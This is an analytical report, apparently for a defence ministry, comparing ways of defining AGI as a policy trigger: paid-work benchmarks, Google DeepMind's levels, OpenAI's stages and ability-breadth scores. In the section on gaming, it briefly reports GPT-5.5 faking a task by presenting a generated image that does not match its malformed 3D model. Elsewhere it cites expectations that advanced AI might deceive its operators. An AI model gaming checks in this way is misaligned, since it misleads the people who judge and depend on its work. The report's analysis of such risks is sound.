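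They then recruited professionals, with 14 years' experience on average, to write tasks from their own work. The 1,320 tasks would each take an expert about seven hours on average. One asks an account manager at a medical equipment company to prepare a price quotation as a spreadsheet. The main results use 220 of the tasks. Other experts in the same occupation ranked unlabelled work by an AI and a professional side by side. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons.

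The judging was careful but not perfectly blind, because some models had recognisable styles and Grok's responses occasionally included its name. Expert judges also agreed with each other only 71% of the time, so the scores depend partly on their taste.

The other benchmark, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), gave a very different result. A team from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests models, collected 240 complete freelance projects, mostly from Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. Each project includes the client's brief, the files given to the freelancer and the finished work. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few large ones raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633. Three evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version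 as at least as good as the freelancer's.

The best system, an agent called Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. It earned a smaller share of the available money, about 1.2% ($1,720 of $143,991), because the projects it completed were cheaper than average. The evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of AI submissions and missing parts in 35.7%, such as an eight-second video for a client who had asked for eight minutes.

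### Why the scores were so far apart

AI matched professionals on nearly half of GDPval tasks but only one in forty Remote Labor Index projects, probably mainly because the two benchmarks test different kinds of work. GDPval tasks mostly involve research and writing, and end in text or office documents (Brand and Burnham, 2026, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*). The Remote Labor Index includes only projects whose results an evaluator can see or hear, so it leans towards design, video, music and 3D models. One project requires a model of a set of earbuds with five animations. AI systems were much weaker at this kind of work than at text.

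The projects in the Index are also longer, and Brand and Burnham think this contributed. But the Center for AI Safety's later *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that, within the Index, models did not fail more often on projects that had taken people longer. They failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, and finished some longer ones in minutes. By contrast, an Economic Index report by Anthropic found that people using its Claude models had less success with longer tasks. This relationship may hold for the tasks people bring to Claude but not for freelance work in general.

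Brand and Burnham note that the first systems to attempt the Index had one hour for each project and little of the relevant software. The testers have since given systems more time and software, so some of the later gains come from better test conditions rather than better models.

Neither benchmark tests the stricter reading of "highly autonomous". Both give the AI everything it needs at the start and accept one finished submission. Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that depend on talking to other people, proprietary software or workers' unwritten knowledge, and they found that models did worse with less context. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require working with a client or in a team. Brand and Burnham conclude that even full marks wouldn't show that AI could do these professions end to end. They expect workers to spend more time delegating tasks and checking the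 results.

### How the scores changed in 2026

By February 2026, the top score on GDPval had risen from 47.6% to 74%, achieved by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. Whether a model outperforms people at most tasks can depend on whether ties count. GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting beat the professional in 50% of comparisons and tied in another 21%, so it exceeded half only if ties are included, which brings its score to 71%.

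The best score on the Remote Labor Index was still about 4% that month. It then rose quickly:

| Date | Best system | Projects completed to a professional standard |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The November figure comes from Anthropic's comparison of models, which the industry analyst Hinchcliffe (2026) reproduced in *The Looming Labor Cliff*. He warns against projecting the trend forward, since the score can't exceed 100% and the projects are a limited sample of paid work. Even so, a ministry that reviewed its triggers once a year would have found that AI could do almost none of these projects at one review and two in five at the next.

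Larger budgets explain part of the rise. In early rounds the testers spent up to $30 on each project, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the benchmark's public leaderboard. By mid-2026 they allowed $150 for Fable 5, along with 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications. If Fable 5 had used its whole budget on every project, each acceptable one would have cost about $950 in AI fees (150 / 0.158), against an average human price of $633. Clients who knew which projects to give it would have paid far less. Still, a system can match professionals on a growing share of projects before it becomes better value across all of them.

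These scores bear on the claim that AGI has already arrived. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it told reporters that the model probably marked the onset of AGI, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*. Astra completed 20.8% of the freelance projects in Anthropic's comparison, so on that measure it did not outperform people at most work, even on computers. OpenAI could reply that the Index overrepresents video and 3D design, and that Astra would do much better on ordinary office work. GDPval supports that reply, since a weaker model had already matched or beaten professionals on nearly three-quarters of its tasks. Two months after Astra's release, the business professor Ethan Mollick called Fable 5.2, which scored about twice as high as Astra on the Index, only "almost"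 AGI, or "jagged AGI", according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

### Employment and productivity statistics

Under other definitions, AI counts as AGI only once it has had a large effect on the economy, whatever its benchmark scores. METR mentions examples including world economic growth of 10% a year and a profit of $100 billion, a figure reported from Microsoft's dealings with OpenAI. Employers are harder to satisfy than benchmark judges, so a large change in the economy would be strong evidence that AI can do real work.

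This evidence would also come late, as Narayanan and Kapoor warned. Patwardhan and colleagues call adoption rates and AI's contribution to growth "lagging indicators", and they built GDPval partly to measure what models could do before employers adopted them.

Suppose that employers in the invented economy, where AI outperforms people at 32% of paid work, hand a tenth of that work to AI in the first year, affecting 3.2% of the wage bill. If the people displaced earned average wages and half of them find other paid work within the year, employment falls by about 1.6%. A mild recession could cause the same fall, so an official looking at that figure would have trouble telling whether AI had caused it, even though AI could already do ten times as much work as employers had given it.

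Evidence from October 2026 fits this pattern of delay. Hong and colleagues wrote that AI's economic impact seemed to be growing more slowly than its benchmark scores, and called this a "productivity paradox". They gave three explanations: developers often design benchmarks to compare new models with old ones rather than with people, they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and companies sometimes train models specifically to score well on them. If those explanations are right, delay doesn't account for the whole gap. The models may be less useful than their scores suggest, and economic statistics may be a more accurate measure of their usefulness.

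It is also not obvious which change in the statistics a ministry should look for. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* presented research with Upwork on the same kind of freelance market that the Remote Labor Index samples. It found that demand was shifting between kinds of work, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. OpenAI sells the technology, and projects that mention AI may be larger for other reasons. But the finding is a reason not to treat a fall in human hours as the sign of AGI, because clients may ask for a bigger project when AI makes part of it cheaper.

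Economic statistics would be least useful for detecting the systems that a defence ministry worries about most. If a rival kept a model inside its intelligence service, no employer would adopt it and no worker would lose a job to it, so the ministry could study that country's economy for years without finding any trace of the model.

### Paid work under the five tests

A benchmark of paid tasks is timelier than economic statistics because testers can score a model within weeks of getting it. The ministry could also set the threshold well below "most", to leave time for the planned action. But outsiders can observe the result only if the developer gives them access to the model, so a foreign laboratory that keeps its best system private won't appear in the scores.

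The charter's wording is too loose for officials to apply consistently, but this is its easiest weakness to fix. An annex could list specific computer tasks, weight them by wages in a base year, and require a single system to do more than half of them from a written brief. It would also have to say whether ties count, how much the AI may spend on each task, and who judges the work. With these additions, the ministry would have written its own definition and kept little more than the name "AGI".

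Gaming is harder to prevent. OpenAI has published the 220 GDPval tasks behind its main results, so a developer could train a model on them. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of their 240 projects private for this reason. But private tasks don't stop a model from faking its work. When asked for a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and pictures of it, GPT-5.5 built a crude, malformed model and used an image generator to make an attractive picture that didn't match it. The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing its human judges with an AI judge, which would make testing much cheaper. The AI judge put GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9%, while human judges put it at 6.3%. It ranked the models in roughly the right order, but its score would have wrongly set off a trigger set at 15%. A rival could also avoid setting off a trigger by submitting a weaker model than its best.

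The most serious problem is that paid work is a poor guide to military danger. A measure weighted by wages gives most weight to the occupations with the highest total pay, and very few people earn a living by breaking into computer networks or designing weapons. If they account for one ten-thousandth of the wage bill, an AI that went from useless to unbeatable at their work would raise the total score by only 0.01 percentage points. A system could also pass 50% by handling sales, bookkeeping and customer complaints, and so set off an alarm without posing any particular military danger.

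GPT-6 Astra shows this mismatch. Franzen noted that OpenAI reported a score of 100% for it on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, while it completed about a fifth of the freelance projects. The two percentages measure different things, but a trigger set at half of all freelance projects would have missed a model with a perfect score on a cyberattack test. Anthropic's latest models show a related gap. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the two are the same underlying model and that Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Both would probably score about the same at designing earbuds, although Mythos is much more useful to an attacker.

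Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that selecting fields by their share of economic output is a mistake, because AI's effects are so unevenly spread. Their benchmark leaves out government and real estate, and includes cybersecurity, biology, chip design and AI's ability to improve itself. They chose these fields because they expect frontier models to matter most there, not to warn of attacks, but the list is much closer to what a defence ministry needs to watch than one based on economic output.

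There is still a military case for measuring paid work, which comes from Gubrud's argument that people limit how much a country can produce and how hard it can fight. A rival whose AI did most of its engineering, logistics and administration could build more weapons and sustain a longer war. Mitre described this slow shift in the balance of power to the Senate, and a broad economic measure would capture it better than a test of hacking. The shift affects decisions about budgets and industrial policy, which can wait for another year of data.

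## Google DeepMind's levels of AGI

The charter sets one threshold, but a ministry may want one for each of its many possible responses, from assigning more analysts to sabotaging a laboratory. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind offered something like this in 2023. Their scale lets people describe how advanced a system is without first agreeing whether it is AGI.

### Six principles

They compared nine earlier definitions and case studies, including Gubrud's and Turing's, and drew from them six principles for a useful definition:

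1. It should describe what a system can do, however the system does it. Consciousness and human-like thinking don't matter.
2. It should measure both generality and performance.
3. It should require cognitive tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but not physical tasks.
4. It should count a system that could do the work, even if nobody has put it to use.
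5. Its tests should resemble things that people do and value in real life.
6. It should mark stages on the path to AGI instead of a single endpoint.

The fourth principle suits an intelligence agency because a model that a rival keeps inside its security service counts as soon as it can do the work, even if employment statistics never show it. The third principle leaves a gap that a defence ministry might not want, because software could reach the top level without any physical skills, even though such skills make a system more general.

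### The grid

The scale is a grid whose rows are levels of performance and whose two columns are narrow and general systems. A system at the 90th percentile does at least as well as 90% of the people in the comparison group.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems, 2023 | General systems, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | About that of an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
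| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Virtuoso (later "Exceptional") | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold (protein shapes), Stockfish (chess) | None |

Level 0 is for technology without AI. A general system at Level 5 is what the authors call artificial superintelligence.

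A model's level on a particular task can differ from its overall level. The best language models of 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple coding, but only Emerging overall. A system's level can also depend on who is using it. Google DeepMind rated DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, as Expert in theory but perhaps only Competent in practice, because most people couldn't write descriptions that produced its best images. A rival's trained operators might therefore get Expert work from a model that seems only Competent when the public uses it.

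### Placements since 2023

The placements in the grid are now out of date, but Google DeepMind's researchers have been slow to move general systems up a level. A 2025 revision of the paper still marked Competent AGI "not yet achieved". *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* likewise put the systems of about 2024 at Emerging. In June 2026, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) described current models as superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough" to be AGI, which it equated with the Competent level. When the company opened a new institute that September, it said that AGI was close, according to *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026).

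By these accounts, the ChatGPT of 2023 and the best models of mid-2026 are on the same level. Yet Genewein and colleagues list things AI had recently done, such as translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Another system autonomously found nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many servers use, and drafted patches for them. Each flaw could let someone with limited access to a machine take fuller control of it. A ministry waiting for Level 2 would have seen no change on the scale while AI gained this ability.

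### The separate scale of autonomy

OpenAI's charter includes autonomy in its definition of AGI, but Morris and colleagues grade autonomy separately, according to how people and the system divide the work.

| Autonomy level | Who does what | Example | General level likely to make it practical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | A person does everything | Sketching with a pencil | None needed |
| 1. Tool | A person controls the task and automates routine parts | Grammar checker | None; narrow AI is enough |
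| 2. Consultant | AI does substantial work when asked | Summarising documents | Emerging |
| 3. Collaborator | Person and AI work as equals | Training with a chess program | Competent |
| 4. Expert | AI leads; a person guides it or does parts of the task | Scientific discovery | Expert |
| 5. Agent | AI works with full autonomy | Autonomous personal assistant | Virtuoso or Superhuman |

More capable systems allow more of these arrangements, but their owners can give them less autonomy than they could handle. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* commends the scale for being explicit about this, because anyone judging a claim of AGI then knows that autonomy isn't a condition. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) objects that the levels describe people's decisions about deployment and don't measure a system's capacity to direct itself.

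That objection matters in intelligence work, because a rival could move a model from Consultant to Agent by changing its permissions, without retraining it. No test of the model would reveal the change, so the ministry would need information about how the rival's staff were using it.

"Levels of AGI" also appears to have forecast agents too late for some kinds of work. It predicted that full autonomy would become practical at around Level 4, but the system that searched the Linux kernel worked autonomously while general AI was still below Level 2. The paper allowed for such exceptions, noting that a general system with uneven abilities might warrant more autonomy on the tasks it does best.

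### Which tasks, and how many

Morris and colleagues deliberately proposed no benchmark, so anyone who wants to use the grid has to supply a test. They also left open which tasks count, what share of them a system must pass, and whether some, such as learning a new skill, should be compulsory. They expected the required share to be "a very high percentage" but probably not 100%, since people aren't good at everything. Later summaries of the levels give the share only as "most" tasks.

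"Levels of AGI" also calls for a "living" benchmark, to which testers keep adding tasks. This makes it harder for developers to train for the test, but it can cause problems for a trigger. Suppose a system must pass 90% of tasks to be rated Competent, and it passes 91 out of 100. Testers then add ten tasks, and the system passes five of them. Its score falls to 96 out of 110, or 87%, and it is no longer Competent, although it hasn't changed. An order would have to specify which edition of the test applies and whether a system can lose a level once it has reached it.

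It is easier to show that a system has not reached a level than that it has. According to the paper, a sceptic need only identify tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. The paper suggests that the remaining failures eventually become too unusual to matter, but it doesn't say when. An official reluctant to act could keep finding exceptions for years.

### Who are the skilled adults?

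The percentiles mean little until someone specifies the comparison group. Suppose a town has 1,000 adults, 100 of whom write software for a living. A system writes better software than 60 of these programmers and 890 of the other 900 adults. Compared with the programmers, it is at the 60th percentile, which makes it Competent at this task. Compared with all adults, it beats 950 out of 1,000, which puts it at the 95th percentile and makes it Expert.

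The gap is wider for rare skills. If only ten of the town's 1,000 adults can analyse malicious software, a system that is worse than all ten but better than everyone else is at the 99th percentile of all adults, which is Level 4. Many of the skills that worry a defence ministry are at least this rare.

GPT-4's level on the US bar exam also depends on the comparison group. In 2023 OpenAI said that GPT-4 had scored in about the top 10% of people taking the exam, which would make it Expert at this one task. That figure fits results from February sittings, when most candidates have already failed once. The same score is at roughly the 62nd percentile among first-time candidates, which is Competent, and roughly the 48th among those who passed, which is just short of Competent.

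Three Google DeepMind papers, all co-written by Shane Legg, compare AI with different groups of people. The 2023 paper uses skilled adults. Burnell and colleagues, in the company's later framework of mental abilities, propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Genewein and colleagues use the median of today's humans and cite "Competent AGI" as the equivalent level, although Competent originally meant the median skilled adult. The three groups would give similar results for a task that nearly everyone does, such as following spoken directions. But a system barely capable of analysing malware would meet Genewein and colleagues' standard, because the median person can't do it at all, and fail the 2023 paper's.

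Even a single set of results can compare a model with different groups of people on different tasks. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) measure how far a model scores above or below the human average on each task, in standard deviations, which show how widely people's scores vary. In their worked example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 on a 15-question mathematics competition where the human average was 6.24 and the standard deviation 3.5. That is (13.2 − 6.24) / 3.5, or 1.99 standard deviations above average, which would put it in about the top 3% if human scores follow a bell curve. On a set of visual puzzles, it scored 1.02 standard deviations below average, in about the bottom 16%. But the mathematics score is compared with those of experts, and the puzzle score with those of people in general. Its mathematics would rank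 even higher among all adults, so its abilities are more uneven than the two figures suggest.

The example also shows that a small difference in score can change a model's level. The next model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 14.25 in mathematics. On the same assumptions, the 99th percentile is about 14.38, so the model is rated Expert but is only roughly an eighth of a question short of Level 4.

A ministry should choose the comparison group according to the danger it fears. If it fears that a hostile state will expand its cyber forces, it should compare AI with professional attackers, because that state already employs some. A ministry worried that AI will make amateurs dangerous should ask how much better the AI is than an amateur. The system in the town could matter for both reasons, so the ministry would need more than one percentile to describe it.

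The group's abilities will also change. Genewein and colleagues call human performance a "moving target" because better technology and education make people more capable. If programmers start using AI, a system that once beat 60% of them might beat only 30% a few years later. It would then drop below Competent without getting any worse. Genewein and colleagues avoid this by comparing AI with today's humans. A drafter could do the same by recording a panel's scores in a base year and the tools its members were allowed to use.

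### OpenAI's five stages

In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had shown its staff a five-stage scale of its own. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists the stages:

1. Chatbots, which can hold a conversation
2. Reasoners, which solve problems at a human level
3. Agents, which can take actions
4. Innovators, which can help with invention
5. Organisations, which can do the work of an organisation

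According to Quartz, a reasoner would match someone with a doctorate but no tools, and an agent could act for a user for several days. OpenAI placed itself at the first stage and close to the second. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked where AGI was on the scale, given that the company's founding mission is to make sure AGI benefits humanity.

Google DeepMind's levels describe how well a system performs compared with people, while OpenAI's stages describe kinds of work. An official could check whether a system keeps working for several days more easily than whether it matches the 90th percentile of a profession. But OpenAI's short definitions don't specify how good the work must be, and "the work of an organisation" could mean running a village shop or an army. A system might also help with an invention before it can be left alone for a week.

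The last stage may also be beyond AGI. Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence as outperforming large groups of human experts, so a ministry that waited for AI to do the work of a large organisation might be waiting for something close to superintelligence. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an interviewer in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as "a moment in time". That view fits a scale well, but a trigger still has to set a point at which someone must act.

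### Several thresholds instead of one

Levels are attractive mainly because a ministry can match them to graded responses. It might assign more analysts when a rival's AI reaches Competent, tighten security around its own model weights at Expert, and consider emergency powers at Virtuoso. If officials misjudge the rival by one level, their response is off by one step, whereas the same mistake with a single threshold could lead them to take every measure or none. A 2026 proposal that the Pentagon define tiers of AGI takes a similar approach.

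Levels also make it harder to move the goalposts because, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes, there is no single threshold to shift. However, it finds no established procedure for revising the levels or the benchmarks, and says that the choice of benchmarks and the certification of results remain linked to Google DeepMind, which has its own systems to rate. The current version of Google DeepMind's paper has already renamed Level 4, so an order that mentioned "Virtuoso AGI" would use a term no longer in it.

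The main difficulty is measuring human performance at every threshold. Suppose a ministry chooses 50 tasks, each taking seven hours, and recruits 100 practitioners for each. That is 35,000 hours of work, or about 20 years for one full-time employee, which a government could afford. But with only 100 people per task, the 99th percentile depends on the single best performer. With 1,000 people per task, ten would score above that percentile, but the work would grow to about 200 years, and some specialities don't have 1,000 practitioners willing to take part. Level 5 is even harder to test, because no sample can show that a system is better than everyone.

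A test that works for one threshold may also fail at another. A perfect score in the mathematics competition is only 2.5 standard deviations above the average, so the test can't distinguish a very good system from a superhuman one.

Levels also don't tell a ministry how sure it is, so a graded plan still needs a required probability for each action.

Google DeepMind has used one of its levels as a planning assumption. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) focus their safety work on Level 4 systems and consider it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030. But they decide when a model needs safeguards against misuse by testing it for particular dangerous capabilities, rather than by relying on its level.

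### Competent and Expert under the five tests

Outsiders could tell whether a model had reached Competent or Expert if they had an agreed test and free access to the model. Competent would be easier to establish, because a small panel of practitioners gives a better estimate of the median than of the 90th percentile. Outsiders could not observe either level in a model that a rival kept secret. Officials also would not agree that a model had reached either level until an annex fixed the tasks, the share of tasks on which the model must reach that level, and the comparison group.

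A trigger set at Competent would give earlier warning than one set at Expert, but possibly not by much. Shah and colleagues assume that AI will advance without large jumps relative to the computing power and research effort put into it, but they allow that progress could be fast, since AI may speed up the research. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, the score on the visual puzzles rose from about the 15th percentile to the 68th, passing the Competent threshold in one step. If a rival's AI improved as quickly in every area, a ministry that tested it once a year might see it go straight from Emerging to Expert.

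The levels are only loosely tied to military danger. Morris and colleagues associate Expert AGI with mass unemployment, and expect the most extreme risks, such as AI deceiving its operators in pursuit of the wrong goal, to emerge mostly at Level 4 and above. Below Expert, they expect harm to come mainly from people misusing AI. Defence ministries worry about hostile states using AI, and the Linux example suggests that this threat can become serious before AI reaches Competent. Expert would be a better sign of a broad shift in economic and military strength, since it requires high performance on a wide range of work.

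Companies and governments can also game both levels. A company that wants to claim a level can choose a weak comparison group. A government that wants to avoid one could do so even more easily, by training a system to attack networks and analyse intelligence but leaving it poor at enough ordinary tasks that it never qualifies as general. The system would stay below Competent AGI and still have every ability the government needed.

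## Definitions by breadth of cognitive ability

Morris and colleagues left open which tasks a general system must be able to do. Breadth definitions specify these from the start by listing human mental abilities. In October 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues published a detailed definition that counts an AI as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They mean one adult, not the combined expertise of all educated adults, and they exclude physical skills and specialised professional know-how.

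### Where the ten abilities come from

The list adapts the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The model draws on more than a century of research using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of test scores that rise and fall together. Suppose tests show that people with large vocabularies also tend to know more history, and that people who can rotate shapes in their heads tend to be good at mazes, but that vocabulary is a weaker guide to skill at mazes. A psychologist might infer two broad abilities, one for knowledge and one for visual thinking.

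*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) explains that the model has three levels. Dozens of narrow abilities, such as scanning a picture for a target, are at the bottom. Broad abilities are in the middle, and general intelligence is at the top because people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in the others. Nearly all major IQ tests now follow this model.

Hendrycks and colleagues derived their ten abilities from it, each worth 10% of the 100% that AGI requires.

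| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Get the top grade in a US school chemistry exam | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a long document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a competition geometry problem | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a pattern of shapes | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Watch a film and answer questions about it | 2% | 4% |
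| Long-term memory storage | Recall a phone number two days later | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech from a noisy recording | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Press a key as soon as a signal appears | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

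GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, and at least 12 of those points came from handling images and sound, on which GPT-4 had scored zero. Someone who saw only the totals might assume all the progress was in reasoning.

### How a test result becomes a score

The definition specifies tasks rather than a fixed dataset, so evaluators can use the best tests available at the time. Anyone with access to a model can grade it. Many of the marks depend on passing a set standard. For the patterns of shapes, testers compare the model with people. It earns no marks below the 50th percentile, half from the 50th to the 90th, and all of them from the 90th upwards.

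These pass marks can hide progress. To earn any points for visual reasoning, a model must score above 80% on each of several benchmarks, including a test of spatial thinking called SPACE. Adam Khoja, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, later tested GPT-5 on part of SPACE. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 70.8%, up from 43.8% for GPT-4o, while people average 88.9%. GPT-5 still earned zero for visual reasoning. A model could therefore improve steadily for a year without its total score changing, and then gain several points at once.

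The human standard also varies from task to task. For speed, a model must match the average well-educated adult. For school subjects, it needs the top grade, which often means doing better than about 80% of the students who take the exam. It must also recall at least 90% of a list of up to 20 words after two days' worth of other experiences, which many people would find hard. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 100% represents mastery of everything they test, which is more than a college degree implies.

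A system could match a typical graduate well before it scored 100%. The written definition of AGI and the score meant to measure it therefore set different thresholds, and an order that quoted the definition could take effect years before one that required a score of 100%.

### Why long-term memory scored zero

GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing long-term memories because they could not reliably retain what they had learned from one session to the next. In these tests, an evaluator shows the model material such as a 3,000-word story, an invented cipher or the names and hobbies of several fictional people. The evaluator then closes the session, disables external tools and asks about the material in a new session. Most tasks specify a gap of 48 hours' worth of other experiences.

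Khoja and Hiscott explain that companies freeze a model after training, so using it doesn't change what it knows. The model can handle a lot of text within a session, which Hendrycks and colleagues count as working memory. Users can keep a project going by feeding old material back in, but this is expensive and becomes impractical over weeks or months.

Khoja and Hiscott think ordinary engineering can probably close every gap except memory in GPT-5's profile, including its tendency to invent facts. They expect memory to need a breakthrough about as large as the one that produced the first reasoning models in 2024. Khoja nevertheless gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. A model could reach 95% with only half the marks for memory if it had full marks for everything else.

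No official scores seem to exist for the models of 2026. In August of that year, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. There are a few indirect signs of progress. In a later note on his essay with Hiscott, Khoja wrote that newer models had made him more confident in his forecast. The consultancy Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra learning to solve unfamiliar puzzles and then losing what it had learned when the run ended. This suggests that storage was still a weakness, but it can't replace results from the full set of tests. A ministry that had written "an AGI score of 80%" into its plan would have had no published score to check when OpenAI released Astra.

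### Averages and weights

A system with full marks for nine abilities and none for storing memories would score 90%, so it would not count as AGI. It might still be extremely dangerous, because an attacker can find and exploit a flaw in a power grid's software without storing memories. Hendrycks and colleagues use almost the same example to warn against relying on their total score. They say such a system would have a form of "amnesia", and recommend publishing all ten scores.

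Fourati objects to how Hendrycks and colleagues combine the scores. An ordinary average lets strength in one ability make up for the complete absence of another, but in people and complex machines the weakest part often limits the whole. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves compare a mind to an engine held back by its worst components, which is hard to reconcile with adding up the scores.

One alternative is the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. A single zero makes the result zero. Low scores reduce the harmonic mean even more, which is ten divided by the sum of 1/score for each ability. The table shows how the invented system's overall score changes as its tenth score rises, with the other nine at 100.

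| Score for the tenth ability | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 90.1 | 63 | 9 |
| 10 | 91 | 79 | 53 |
| 50 | 95 | 93 | 91 |

The ordinary average is nearly the same whether or not the system can remember anything. The geometric mean is too sensitive, jumping from 0 to 63 when the system's memory improves from none to almost none. That trivial improvement would activate a trigger set at 60.

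Fourati tries to avoid both extremes by using a family of averages. Each one raises the scores to a power p, takes their ordinary average, and raises the result to the power 1/p. This gives the ordinary average when p is 1 and the harmonic mean when p is −1, and it approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. Fourati then averages the results for values of p from −1 to 1. On this measure, GPT-5 scores 24%, down from an ordinary average of 58%, and GPT-4 scores 7%, down from 27%. Fourati's 58% is one point higher than the figure given by Hendrycks and colleagues.

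Fourati supports the lower figures by pointing out that GPT-5 scored about 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. This is weak evidence, because percentages on unrelated scales can be close by chance. Fourati also replaces zeros with a tiny positive number to keep the formulas working, so the paper gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. With a true zero for memory, the mean would be 0.

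These stricter averages also depend on how the abilities are divided. If Hendrycks and colleagues had treated memory storage and retrieval as one ability, GPT-5's same test results would have earned it 4 of the 20 available points on it, or 20%. The geometric mean of the nine abilities would then be about 54 instead of 0.

Changing the weights can reverse the ranking of two systems. If system A scores 100 for knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning and speed, and 30 for everything else, while system B scores 60 for all ten abilities, A leads by 65 to 60 with equal weights. If A's five best abilities count for 40% of the total instead of 50%, B leads by 60 to 58. No choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead of GPT-5, because GPT-5 did at least as well on all ten. But two laboratories with different priorities might easily produce systems like A and B.

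Hendrycks and colleagues defend equal weights as a form of "agnosticism". In people, skill at solving unfamiliar problems predicts other test scores well, so a psychologist might want to give it more weight. They doubt that this holds for AI, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. Equal weights are reasonable for researchers who want a general measure of progress, but a defence ministry needs some abilities more than others. In the published scheme, keeping a rhythm and judging simple music together count for 2%, the same as deductive reasoning.

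### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues do not calculate a total score, so they need no weights. They published their framework in March 2026, partly because they thought earlier efforts, including that of Hendrycks and colleagues, covered too little of human cognition and lacked robust comparisons with people.

Their list also has ten entries, which they call faculties. Eight are basic:

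- perception
- generation, which means producing text, speech or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowing and controlling one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting a habitual response

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

Both lists include perception, memory and reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues list knowledge, mathematics, and reading and writing separately, while Burnell and colleagues distribute them among broader faculties. Burnell and colleagues have separate entries for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. They leave out speed because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, though they still want testers to measure it.

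Some of the differences matter for security. Burnell and colleagues include understanding and writing computer code, and their social skills include persuasion and deception, which they note could be harmful. Hendrycks and colleagues don't list programming or manipulating people as separate abilities among their ten. Their test closest to manipulation, worth 2% of the total score, checks whether a model understands what other people know and believe.

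Under the framework, testers first give the AI many tasks for each of the ten faculties, using private questions and an independent auditor. They then give the same tasks, instructions and tools to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Finally, they calculate the share of those adults the AI outperforms on each faculty and plot the results as a profile.

A profile gives an analyst more information than a total score, but someone still has to decide which profile should trigger action. Burnell and colleagues describe several kinds, such as a system above the human median on all ten faculties, without saying which would count as AGI. Small measurement errors matter if the trigger requires success on all ten. Suppose a system is above the median on every faculty, and each test independently has a 90% chance of showing this. The chance that all ten tests show it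 is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, so the ministry would miss such a system nearly two times in three.

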